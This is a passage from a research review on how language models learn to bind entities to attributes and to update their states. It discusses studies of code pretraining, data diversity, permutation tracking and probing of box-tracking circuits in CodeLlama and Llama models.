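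Li and Webb don't establish why the large network eventually switches. In other experiments, a penalty on large weights often causes such late changes, but they trained without one.

### From roles to binding

Li and Webb also trained networks to match entities with attributes. A typical prompt would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with the answer "tall". The words are again arbitrary tokens, and the pairings change from prompt to prompt.

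Li and Webb change the vector at the final "Bob" by subtracting the average vector for questions about the second pair and adding the average vector for questions about the first. If the network uses binding IDs, it should then answer "friendly".

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| No role bias | 100% |
| Full role bias | 44% |
| Vocabulary of five | 23% |
| Larger vocabularies | at or near 100% |

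The vocabulary of five is an extreme case. It allows at most 800 prompts (20 ordered pairs of entities times 20 ordered pairs of attributes times two questions), so a network can memorize them all without binding entities to attributes.

Role bias is harder to interpret here than in the first task. With full bias, some words are always entities and others are always attributes. But a word's role is already clear from its position, since entities always come first and third. Knowing that "Bob" is an entity doesn't help the network tell whether Bob is friendly or tall, so fixed roles don't provide the same shortcut. The fall to 44% might mean that the network represents binding differently for each word, or that the average vectors don't work for words in unfamiliar roles.

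Patching gave better evidence about the mechanism. Li and Webb ran the network on "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", where the answer to both is "friendly". They then copied the output of particular heads from the first run into the second. Copying the output of two first-layer heads pushed the answer towards "tall", the attribute in the first pair of the second prompt. These heads therefore carry the pair's position, like the position heads in Llama-7B, and later heads fetch the attribute.

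But with only two pairs in a fixed format, the first attribute is always the second token, so a network could learn each attribute's position without giving the pair a marker that would still work if the layout changed. An ordinary induction head could also solve the task, because the answer always follows the earlier mention of the same entity. The experiment also doesn't test how data affect updating, because no attribute changes after the pairs appear.

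### Rare items and repeated pairs

Diversity also mattered in earlier experiments on in-context learning, the use of examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label a ninth handwritten character after a sequence of eight, each followed by its label.

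Each character kept the same label throughout most of these training runs, so the model could either memorize the label or copy it from an earlier appearance in the sequence. To see which it had learned, the researchers tested it on two new characters with randomly assigned labels. The model can't have memorized these labels, so it has to link each character to the label beside it, which is a form of binding.

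Success required that characters recur within a sequence (burstiness) and that the training data contain many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 improved copying and slowed memorization. Copying also improved when a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one.

These results fit Li and Webb's well. In both, models learned to copy or compare within the prompt when learning about each item separately was slow. Chan and colleagues' data also show that a model can learn to use the context even when memorizing every label would have worked.

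In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is its rank (1 for the most common word). Chan and colleagues tested more general versions of this Zipfian distribution, in which frequency is proportional to 1/*x*^α. When all characters were equally common (α = 0), the model copied labels but memorized none. As α grew, it memorized the common characters and gradually lost the ability to copy. At α = 1, close to the value for natural languages, it did both well.

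Copying may still disappear with longer training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning often gave way to memorized answers while the training loss continued to fall. This is the opposite of Li and Webb's late switch, probably because memorized labels were correct in Singh and colleagues' training data, whereas Li and Webb's unbiased prompts have no fixed roles to memorize. In their later study, Singh and colleagues also found a setup in which in-context learning persists.

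Something similar happens in language models trained on ordinary text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that early in training, BERT models could infer a word's part of speech from context even for random tokens, but they later lost this ability and relied more on the word itself. Many words have a usual part of speech, so natural text contains some of the role bias that Li and Webb created artificially.

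Repetition is important for simple copying too. To measure its effect on induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text sampled from real word-pair statistics, varying two properties. Frequency is how often a token A reappears after an earlier A followed by B. Reliability is how often B then follows again. The heads formed above a boundary of roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

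B must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. How reliably B follows had more than twice as much influence as how frequent the repeats are. A Zipfian distribution made a difference only near the boundary.

If binding depends on similar conditions, a model would learn to look up a link from text in which that link stays the same. Text in which links often change would make copying less reliable, but it might be better for learning to update them. No published experiment seems to have varied how often links change. These studies also don't test real code, although it has something in common with data with low role bias, because variable names take new values from one program to the next.

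### Is attention necessary?

Li and Webb conclude that whether a network learns abstract mechanisms depends mainly on data diversity, not architecture. They removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for abstract roles, such as the separate queries, keys and values in attention, and the flip rate stayed at about 90–100%. They then trained a network without attention, made only of MLP layers that receive the whole prompt at once. With 10,000 words, it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to learn the task instead of 20,000. An MLP network also reached 100% on the binding task.

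The flip rate is a less specific test for MLP networks than for transformers. In a transformer, Li and Webb change the vector at one word. An MLP network has a single vector for the whole prompt, so changing it also changes whatever the network has already computed about the answer. The result shows that adding a fixed vector switches the rule, but how the network represents that rule is unknown.

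Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, independently found that MLP networks could learn from examples in a prompt about as well as transformers given the same amount of computation. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, however, recurrent networks of the same size and depth as the transformer never did better than chance at using the examples. The two results needn't conflict, because an MLP network can compare all the positions in a short prompt directly, while a recurrent network reads one item at a time and has to store earlier ones. Together they suggest that networks can learn the task without attention, but that architecture still matters.

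*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that architecture matters for words a network has never seen. One of its tasks is a small binding problem in which the network must give the output of a program such as "a = 1; b = −1; print(a)", here 1, when the variable names never appeared in training. MLP networks fail on such tasks however much data they receive. Li and Webb apparently tested new combinations of words that the network had already seen, so their result doesn't contradict the proof.

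For a simplified transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved a limit on the error with unseen names. With high probability,

error ≤ *C*√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*) + *C*√(1/*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* controls how often the limit may fail, and *C* is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity *ρ* is 1 divided by the probability that the most common name appears in an example. If each example uses two of *V* equally common names, that probability is 2/*V*, so *ρ* is *V*/2.

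More examples shrink only the first term. Shrinking the second requires more names in the data, and quadrupling the number of names halves it. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that vocabulary matters separately from the amount of data. However, the proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer with only its last layer trained and a number as its output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that when the answer is an unseen word, large transformers can fail even to copy it unless each attention head is slightly modified.

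### Comparing entities is a different task

Training data also affects shortcuts in a language model of realistic size, though for a different ability. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tests models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The prompt doesn't supply the facts, as it would in a binding test, so a model has to retrieve the areas from its weights and compare them.

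The researchers first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that correctly compared countries' areas. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from how often each country appeared in the training text, the order of the countries in the question, and the countries' actual areas.

The models began by favouring countries they had seen more often. This works fairly well for area, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text. Next, the models tended to choose whichever country came in a particular position in the question. Some then learned to use the areas. When comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never learned to use the areas. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from using frequency to using the areas. They learned the comparison faster when the countries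 appeared about equally often.

The OLMo 2 models, which trained on natural text without these added sentences, followed the same order. The 32B model began to use the areas after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about 1 trillion, while the 1B and 7B models never did.

| Model | Accuracy on country area at the first checkpoint | After the main stage of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 59.8% | 60.9% |
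| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 66.7% | 74.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 56.4% | 84.5% |

Accuracy alone is misleading here too. The 7B model scored about as well at the first checkpoint, after 5 billion tokens, as after nearly 4 trillion, even though it had switched from one shortcut to another. The researchers changed the data only for the small models, so they don't claim to have shown that data caused the same phases in OLMo 2.

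A model can also fail to compare entities but still bind them. OLMo 2 7B did much better than chance on Ravulapalli and colleagues' word-pair test, even though it never learned to compare the sizes of countries.

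## Why would code help?

Code can teach a model entity tracking only if some tokens in the code are hard to predict without tracking entities. The short Python program below contains a few such tokens. Each list represents a box, and after each # the programmer has noted what the line prints.

| Line | Code | What predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x = ["cup", "rope"]` | Grammar predicts the brackets and quotation marks, but nothing predicts the objects |
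| 2 | `y = ["key"]` | The same |
| 3 | `x.remove("cup")` | Binding makes "cup" and "rope" likelier than "key" |
| 4 | `print(y)  # ['key']` | Binding predicts "key" |
| 5 | `print(x)  # ['rope']` | Updating predicts "rope" |

To predict "key" in line 4, a model has to link y to the list in line 2. Line 5 requires updating, because a model that copied line 1 would wrongly start with "cup". In line 3, binding only narrows the choice. It makes "key" unlikely, because Python stops with an error if a program removes something that isn't in the list.

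Programmers usually leave out comments like these, so ordinary code rarely states what a variable contains after a change. The variable's value matters mostly where it limits what the programmer can sensibly write next, as in line 3. So the training signal for updating may be weaker than the amount of code suggests.

### The candidate explanations

Kim and Schuster proposed that code helps because writing it correctly requires keeping track of variables' values. Kim and colleagues repeat this hypothesis but consider how code helps an open question. If the hypothesis is right, programs whose variables change value should help most, and the gain should be largest when a model has to update an entity's state.

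Code may also help because memorized associations are of little use in it. The name x may stand for a list in one program and a number in the next, so a model can't rely on what x usually contains. This explanation is an inference from the small networks that learned binding only when their training data were varied enough. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) similarly suggest in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that code combines the same names and functions in many different ways. If this explanation is right, training on code should improve binding, but not necessarily updating.

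Code also has long, regular dependencies, since a program may use a name that it defined hundreds of lines earlier. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that code teaches "long-range state-tracking capabilities", which combines this idea with Kim and Schuster's. If long dependencies were enough, other data with long, regular dependencies should help as much as code, even if it has no variables.

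The gain might also have little to do with tracking. Any further training could have produced it, in which case the same amount of prose would work as well. Or code might teach a model to answer in a strict format. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) makes this argument about tool calls, the structured commands that a model writes for other software. Colons, quotation marks and brackets are much more common in code than in prose, and the quotation marks and brackets are almost always paired correctly. Extending this argument to entity tracking is again an inference. If it is right, there should be no gain on a test that doesn't depend on the form of the answer. Kim and colleagues' constrained decoding fixed part of the answer's form, but the model still had to list the objects correctly and stop at the right point.

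### Replacing prose with code

Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters from scratch, each on 84 billion tokens. The prose came from C4, a collection of English web pages filtered to remove anything that looked like code. They replaced between 0% and 90% of this prose with Python code and trained five models on each mixture. Adding code therefore reduced the amount of prose without increasing the total amount of training.

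Of the 19 tests Muennighoff and colleagues used, the closest to entity tracking is bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions. Some questions are about where a person or object is after several moves, and others test counting, simple deduction or directions. They also trained smaller models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 55 billion training tokens, on C4 and on OSCAR, a less filtered collection of web pages that contains some code. The table shows the percentage of bAbI answers that exactly matched the correct one.

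| Python in the training data | 4.2B model, rest C4 | 2.8B model, rest C4 | 2.8B model, rest OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 4.6 | 16.6 |
| 20% | 13.8 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| 30% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| 50% | 23.2 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| 90% | 24.6 | not tested | not tested |

More training can't explain these gains. Even a model with 8.7 billion parameters scored 0.0 after 178 billion tokens of C4, while one trained on the same amount of OSCAR scored 20.4. The comparisons between Llama 2 and Code Llama didn't include a similar control model trained on prose.

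It is much less clear that the models learned to track anything. Some bAbI questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get some right. The C4 models' score of exactly zero, in tests that gave up to five worked examples, therefore suggests that they never produced an answer in the right form. C4 also includes only lines that end in punctuation, so a one-word answer on its own line would have been rare in the training text. A model might have named the right room and then kept writing, which would count as wrong.

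The highest scores are also low enough that they could come largely from guessing. By a rough estimate, a model that knew only the kind of answer each question needed, such as yes/no or a room name, would get about a fifth of the questions right. The published scores combine all the bAbI tasks, so they don't show whether scores on the questions about moving objects improved.

WebNLG tests how well a model turns database records into sentences. Scores on it also improved as soon as the training data included code, rising from 4.8 with no code to 9.5 with 10% code. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that state tracking helps here too, but the records describe no changes to track. Familiarity with structured text seems a simpler explanation, and it might also explain much of the bAbI result.

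The OSCAR models could already answer some bAbI questions, and adding Python hardly helped them. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to the code already in OSCAR. But OSCAR also contains other text that C4's filters removed, such as lists and lines without punctuation, so code may not be the reason.

### Code in place of prose, or on top of it

Petty and colleagues used two designs. In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the prose. In the second, every model had the full 132 billion tokens of prose, with code added until it made up as much as half of the total. For a share of code *m*, the total is

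total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

so a model with 50% code trained on 264 billion tokens. For each of these totals, they also trained a model on that many tokens of prose alone, as a control for the extra training. The models were small, at 374 million parameters, and each mixture had five runs.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to translate sentences into logical formulas, using the COGS dataset. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula labels the hedgehog *x*₁ and the cake *x*₄, then marks *x*₁ as the eater and *x*₄ as what was eaten. This resembles binding, since the model has to use the same label each time it refers to the same thing. A simpler version, COGS-vf, replaces the labels with the words themselves. The hardest test sentences use familiar grammar in new places, such as attaching "on the bed" to the subject when such phrases followed only objects in training.

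Code helped most on these hard sentences in the simpler version. As the share of code rises from 0% to 100%, the fitted trend predicts a gain of 14.7 percentage points when code replaces prose and 16.5 when code is added to it. When code was added, models trained with it also beat those trained on the same amount of prose alone, so code helped on this task in a way that more prose did not.

The results are less informative about binding. Code helped most in the version without labels, while accuracy on the hard sentences with labels stayed near zero at every mixture. This isn't evidence against binding, because those sentences were too hard for every model to detect a difference between models.

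Petty and colleagues also tested whether code had only improved the format of the answers. Code made almost no difference to how often the brackets in a formula were balanced. This is a rough check, since a formula can have balanced brackets and still break other rules. But all the models reached 100% accuracy on the kinds of sentences they had trained on, so they had learned the format. Better formatting is therefore unlikely to explain these gains.

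The benefit disappeared when the output was ordinary English. Petty and colleagues trained the same models to turn active sentences into passive ones, and those with more code in their pretraining data did worse. In the second design, models pretrained on prose alone also did better on the harder sentences than those pretrained on mixtures with code. If code had taught a general skill at combining familiar parts in new ways, it should have helped here too. The boxes task falls between these cases because its answers are in English but follow a rigid pattern.

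They also ran the models on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, without fine-tuning. Models trained on more code did better at arithmetic but worse on general knowledge and on questions about what a speaker implies. One BigBench task involves tracking objects as people swap them, but they don't discuss it separately, and models this small would probably do little better than guessing.

Petty and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent study by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). They report that this study also kept the total amount of text fixed and used models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Scores on tests of world knowledge fell as the share of code grew, and performance on natural-language tasks fell when code made up more than 25% of the data. Petty and colleagues don't mention any test of entity tracking in the study.

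### Altering the code

If code helps because of a particular property, removing that property should remove the benefit. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from five families (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on many altered versions of the same 120,000 programming examples. In some versions, they removed the spaces, renamed the variables, replaced keywords such as "if" with nonsense, or moved comments to the wrong places. In others, a language model rewrote the programs as pseudocode (a simplified mixture of code and English), flowcharts, or numbered steps in English.

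Nearly every alteration lowered performance below that of the original code. Structural changes did more damage than changes to names, keywords or comments, especially on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code except when the model had to write programs, so the exact syntax was not essential. The numbered English steps generally worked worst, although they kept the program's logic and order.

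Changing names and comments leaves every link between a variable and its value intact, so this finding doesn't show that following values is unimportant. If `count` becomes `var_2` throughout a program, a model still has to follow the same value from line to line. The numbering restarts in each program, so `var_2` stands for something different every time. If models learn binding from new pairings, renaming should help them learn it, or at least do no harm. But the study's tests cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, and none measures entity tracking.

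The evidence that code helped at all is also uneven. Waheed and colleagues compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on code, on English instructions and on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions trained on code did best on 64% of the natural-language tasks, but this would happen about half the time by chance if all four models were equally good. The result for mathematics and code understanding is more convincing, at 86%. All the models had finished pretraining before they were fine-tuned, so the experiment shows how altered code affects models that had probably already learned real code.

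### Execution traces

An execution trace records the values of a program's variables as it runs. For the program at the start of this section, the trace would show that x contains only the rope after line 3. A model trained on traces has to predict values that ordinary code leaves unstated. If code helps because it requires following values, traces should be especially good at teaching a model to update them.

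After pretraining Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained it on records of Python programs running and of software agents acting in a computing environment. *CWM* (2025) reports that the model can simulate Python code step by step. The team built it for research on code generation, not on entity tracking in prose, and a fair test of the effect of these records would need an otherwise identical model trained without them.

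A model that tracks variables well in Python might not track the contents of boxes described in English as well. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on both text and code were much better at tracking variables' states when the prompt was in code. The weights were the same for both kinds of prompt, so part of what a model learns from code may be hard for it to use when the prompt is in prose.

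### Data with structure but no meaning

Researchers can use artificial data to study structure apart from almost everything else in code. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers first on sequences generated by simple programs, then on tasks such as looking up a value, adding numbers and sorting. One kind of sequence consisted only of balanced brackets, such as "( [ ] )". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open as the sequence goes on.

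In the lookup task, a model sees 30 pairs of keys and values, then must give the value for one of the keys. This is a simple form of binding. Models reached 98% accuracy after training on brackets, compared with 10% for models trained only on the lookup task. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the artificial sequences, keeping the same symbols but destroying their order.

These results support the explanation based on long, regular dependencies, because the brackets contain no variables or English. They also fit findings that binding in language models depends on attention heads. In a variant where models first learned to copy sequences, keeping only the attention layers and resetting the others led to accuracy on the lookup task 80 percentage points higher than keeping all the weights.

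But both groups of models trained on the lookup task itself, for the same number of tokens. The brackets made lookup easier to learn, and the models without them might have caught up if trained for longer. Looking up a value also doesn't require tracking changes. Another artificial dataset is closer to the boxes task, since the model must give the final contents of a stack after items are added and removed. However, none of the tasks that followed required giving the state of something after a change.

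Jiang and colleagues also found that a small amount of artificial data speeds up pretraining in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Models given this data needed only 55% as much C4 text, or 67% as much code, to predict it as well as models trained without the artificial data. But predicting text or code better overall doesn't show that a model has become better at tracking entities.

### An experiment that would decide

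None of these researchers set out to measure entity tracking by itself. The bAbI scores come closest, but they also depend on other skills and may mostly reflect the form of the answers. Kim and Schuster's explanation is still plausible, but the controlled experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Muennighoff and colleagues have released models trained with and without code. An easy first step would be to test these models on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories. Comparing the probabilities each model gives to a right and a wrong ending would show whether the model trained without code tracks nothing or only fails to answer in the right form.

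To find out which property of code matters, researchers would have to train new models. Each could start from the same prose-only model and continue on the same number of tokens, half of them prose and the other half one of the following:

| Second half of the data | What it removes |
|---|---|
| More prose | All code |
| Ordinary code | Nothing |
| Code with the variables swapped at random within each program | The links between names and values |
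| Code in which every change creates a new variable | Old values that a change makes wrong |
| Code that uses each name for the same value in every program | New pairings of names and values |
| Code cut into short pieces and shuffled | Long dependencies |

The version with swapped variables keeps the brackets, keywords and layout of real code. If it helped as much as ordinary code, the benefit would come from format or some other surface feature. In the version where changes create new variables, line 3 of the program above would make a new list, x2, and leave x alone. A model would still have to work out what x2 contains, but it could no longer go wrong by repeating the variable's old contents. If this version improved binding as much as ordinary code but improved updating less, that would be good evidence that models learn to update from variables whose values change.

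Researchers would need to give each model both the boxes task, with results split by the number of operations, and a binding test without operations. They would score both tests by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so that skill with the answer format can't produce the difference. The models would have to be fairly large or the tests fairly easy, since even Code Llama 7B did no better than the random baseline on questions with operations.

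## Do trained models update states or only look facts up?

A model that correctly names what is in a box whose contents have changed might update the box's state after every sentence, or it might work out the answer only when the question comes. Researchers have investigated which method models use, both in models they trained on state changes and in pretrained models that can already handle some of them.

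### Training on the boxes task

Flan-T5 almost always failed on boxes whose contents had changed, so Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, the model from which Google made Flan-T5, on the boxes task. They split the data into training and evaluation sets in several ways. The fine-tuned T5 could track changes to some extent, even when the evaluation used objects absent from training or longer series of operations. It had partial success with descriptions that shared few words with the training data. Its accuracy fell as the evaluation data differed more from the training data.

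T5 couldn't succeed just by putting new object names into a description it had seen in training. Kim and Schuster gave each initial state a signature, which lists the number of objects in each box. For example, 2111111 means two objects in the first box and one in each of the other six. They made sure that no initial description in the evaluation data matched one from training in everything but the object names.

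So a transformer pretrained mainly on text can learn to apply operations without a large amount of code. The result is weaker evidence about what pretraining contributed, because fine-tuning may have brought out an ability T5 already had or taught it a new one. It would help to compare a pretrained model with one of the same design that starts from random weights and so can learn only from the fine-tuning data. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) made that comparison on a more abstract task.

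### Rearranging three objects

In this task, a model reads a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give their order after each one. Here is a short example with three objects:

| Step | Rearrangement | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | coin, drum, map |
| 1 | swap the first and second | drum, coin, map |
| 2 | swap the second and third | drum, map, coin |
| 3 | swap the first and third | coin, map, drum |
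| 4 | move the first to the end | map, drum, coin |

Li and colleagues trained models on about 900,000 series of 100 rearrangements, starting from Pythia-160M in most experiments. A model could work through the steps in order, one per layer, but Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. The researchers found no sign of this method, and every model they examined closely seemed to use one of two faster ones.

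The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements before working out the order of the objects at any step. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the first and second. One layer can compute both combinations at the same time. The next layer combines the two results into a single rearrangement, which swaps the first and third objects and so turns "coin, drum, map" into "map, drum, coin". Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

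The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the final order is an odd or even number of swaps from the start. Steps 1 to 3 take one swap each and step 4 takes two, which makes five. That total is odd, which rules out three of the six possible orders. The model can count the odd steps in a few layers because their sequence doesn't matter. It then chooses among the remaining three orders by combining neighbouring steps, much as in the first method.

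Probes and patching distinguished the two methods. In some models, a probe could read whether the order was odd or even from early layers, but could read the order itself only from later ones. Around the second layer, the probe gave the right order a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had narrowed six possible orders to three. Only these models had attention heads that attended mainly to the odd steps. Li and colleagues caution that such patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given method.

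### What decides which method a model learns

Models that used the associative algorithm learned faster than the other kind and usually stayed accurate on longer series. Both kinds were accurate up to about the length of the training series, then got worse abruptly.

Li and colleagues could tell early in training which method a model would end up with. Models that ended up with the parity method learned to get the parity right over the whole series before they learned the exact order. The other models improved at both together.

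Architecture and starting weights affected which method a model learned, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and the parity method about equally often, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they started from pretrained weights and the parity method if they started from random ones. Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changed which method a model learned.

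Pretraining was therefore not necessary for learning to track these changes. In Pythia, though, it steered the model towards the associative algorithm, which works better on long series. Li and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial documents whose only words were the six rearrangements of three objects, some of which occurred together more often than others. Models first trained to predict these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training first on completely random documents had no effect, and training first on predicting parity pushed models towards the parity method.

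These documents contained no state to track, so training data can influence how a model later updates states without giving it practice at updating them. But all these models then trained on the task itself, with the correct order provided after every step. Ordinary text rarely includes such step-by-step answers, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in natural language.

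### Why the boxes task demands less

In the basic boxes task, each operation names the object it affects, and each object exists only once. A model needs only the last sentence that mentions the bell to find it, and it can list the contents of Box 2 by collecting every object whose last mention places it there. An instruction like "Swap the first and third" names no object, so its effect depends on everything that came before it.

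*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between kinds of assignment in a program. Its benchmark, StateBench, tests each kind on long series of changes.

| Kind of assignment | Example | Open pretrained models | Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | good | good |
| A new value replaces the old | x = 4, later x = 2 | clearly worse | good |
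| The new value depends on the old | x = x + 5 | unreliable | worse as the series grows |
| Variables exchange values | (x, y) = (y, x) | fail completely | worse as the series grows, near zero on the hardest problems |

The task in the first row requires only binding, and the task in the second requires the simplest form of updating. The difference in the open models' performance on the two is good evidence that pretraining can leave a model much better at looking up a value than at replacing one. The latest commercial models no longer show that difference on this test, but they still have trouble when a change depends on the current state.

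The basic boxes task seems to belong in the second row. The operation "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" is closer to the last row, which is consistent with text-davinci-003's difficulty with it.

Transformers trained directly on StateBench's data didn't learn the hardest kind of problem in it, even at the lengths they were trained on. However, Li and colleagues' models learned to track five objects through 100 rearrangements, so success probably depends on the length of the series and the details of training.

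### What the model knows when the question comes

Tang and colleagues looked for state updating in three pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, without training them on the task. They first tested whether a model tracks the contents of all seven boxes as it reads. For each of 100 objects, they trained a probe to predict which box the object was in, if any, from the model's vector at the end of "Box 1 contains the". For objects mentioned in the story, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B (chance was about 12%). Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). Llama 3.1 70B showed the same contrast.

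The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the objects mentioned are not in the queried box, so a probe that always predicted "no" would also score well. An appendix gives two stricter measures, recall (the share of the objects in a box that the probe identified) and precision (the share of the objects it predicted to be in the box that were there).

| Model and place in the text | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
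|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, box number in an operation | 85 | 51 | 15 |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| CodeLlama-13B, last word of the question | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Accuracy is nearly the same at an operation and at the last word, but precision in CodeLlama-13B rises from 13% to 57%. The model apparently brings the contents together only at the end of the question. Drożdż and Heilbron describe people as implicitly updating while they follow a story, but Tang and colleagues found no sign of this in CodeLlama-13B or Llama 3.1 70B.

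The probes in the first two rows read only the last layer, where a model prepares to predict the next word, so they could have missed a state stored in an earlier layer. But a separate search in CodeLlama-13B for a running record of which objects exist or have been removed also gave results close to chance.

The model might still apply the operations in order across its layers once it reaches the question. Suppose Box 2 starts with the cup and the rope, then gains the bell, then loses the rope. If the model worked through these changes in order, a probe for the contents before the rope was removed should be most accurate at an earlier layer than a probe for the final contents. Tang and colleagues found that probes for earlier and later states were most accurate in about the same layers, even on questions the model answered correctly. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences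 in parallel.

This differs from the layer-by-layer combination in Li and colleagues' models. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because every operation in the boxes task names the objects. A model that can retrieve the answer from the text has less need to work out intermediate states. The training also differed. Li and colleagues trained their models on the correct order after every step, while these language models had only ordinary pretraining.

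### Adding an object is binding again

If the coin starts in Box 1 and a later sentence adds the bell, Box 1 contains both objects. Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B finds each object and identified two circuits. Both circuits have the four groups of attention heads that Prakash and colleagues had found in Llama-7B.

The circuits share many of the later heads, which pass on an object's position and fetch the object, but few of the earlier heads, which link an object to its box and find the matching box number. Tang and colleagues tested whether different heads did the same job by replacing one group at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit. The replacement worked best for the heads that link objects to boxes, even though the circuits share few of these heads.

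They also identified the directions in the model's vectors that carry the position of an object from the initial description. The same directions carried the position of an added object equally well. The model apparently processes "Put the bell into Box 1" as another statement of where an object is, so it only has to retrieve two objects instead of one, without revising anything.

On questions with one added object, CodeLlama-13B's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually named either the original contents or the addition, not both. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 62% and 1%. The circuits therefore explain how these models find a first correct object, but not how they put together a full list.

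This weakness probably also explains why the models' scores without worked examples rose and fell as the number of operations increased. CodeLlama-13B got 5.1% right after one operation, 23.1% after two, 5.0% after three and 11.6% after four, and Llama 3.1 70B's scores went up and down in the same way. Most boxes in this version start with one object, and most operations add or remove one, so after an odd number of operations a box usually holds either nothing or two objects. Those are the answers CodeLlama-13B gets wrong most often.

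### Removal works by suppression

Removal requires the model to leave something out, so it can't work like another binding. Tang and colleagues studied how the model does this by comparing CodeLlama-13B's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2".

Adding the sentence that removed the jar from Box 2 raised the scores of most objects in the story, perhaps because it made the task clearer. The jar's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though by less, when the question was about a different box, so the model was partly suppressing the jar everywhere.

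To find the source, Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a given object had never been in a given box, was there, or had been removed. In a removal sentence, the probes could detect the signal for removal, or "remove tag", at both the object's name and the box number. The researchers then erased the tag from one layer at a time. Erasing it at the word "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again, usually along with the other objects in the box. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on whether the model listed the jar. So the model encoded which box the jar had been removed from, but didn't appear to use that information.

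For additions, the box number mattered more. Erasing the "exist tag" at the box number stopped the model from naming the added object, but it still named the original one. A move puts a remove tag on the object and an exist tag at the number of its new box.

In the original boxes task, a model can suppress an object everywhere and still give the right answer. Doing so may also help the model predict most ordinary text, since after a sentence about someone eating the last apple, the apple is usually less likely to be mentioned in any container. However, no experiment has traced the tag to particular training data.

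### The errors it predicts

If removal is tied to the object's name, it should fail whenever the name isn't enough. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such cases. In the first, a sentence removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. In the second, both boxes contain a pill and only one pill is removed. In the third, somebody removes the peach and then puts it into another box. The error column shows how often the model wrongly left out the object. The next column shows how often erasing the remove tag from the best single layer restored the object to the answer, and the last shows the error rate that would remain.

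| Case | Model | Error (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Error left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object is in another box | CodeLlama-13B | 84 | 66 | 29 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 49 | 59 | 20 |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56 | 73 | 15 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 27 | 74 | 7 |
| Object put back | CodeLlama-13B | 62 | 24 | 47 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 50 | about 1 |

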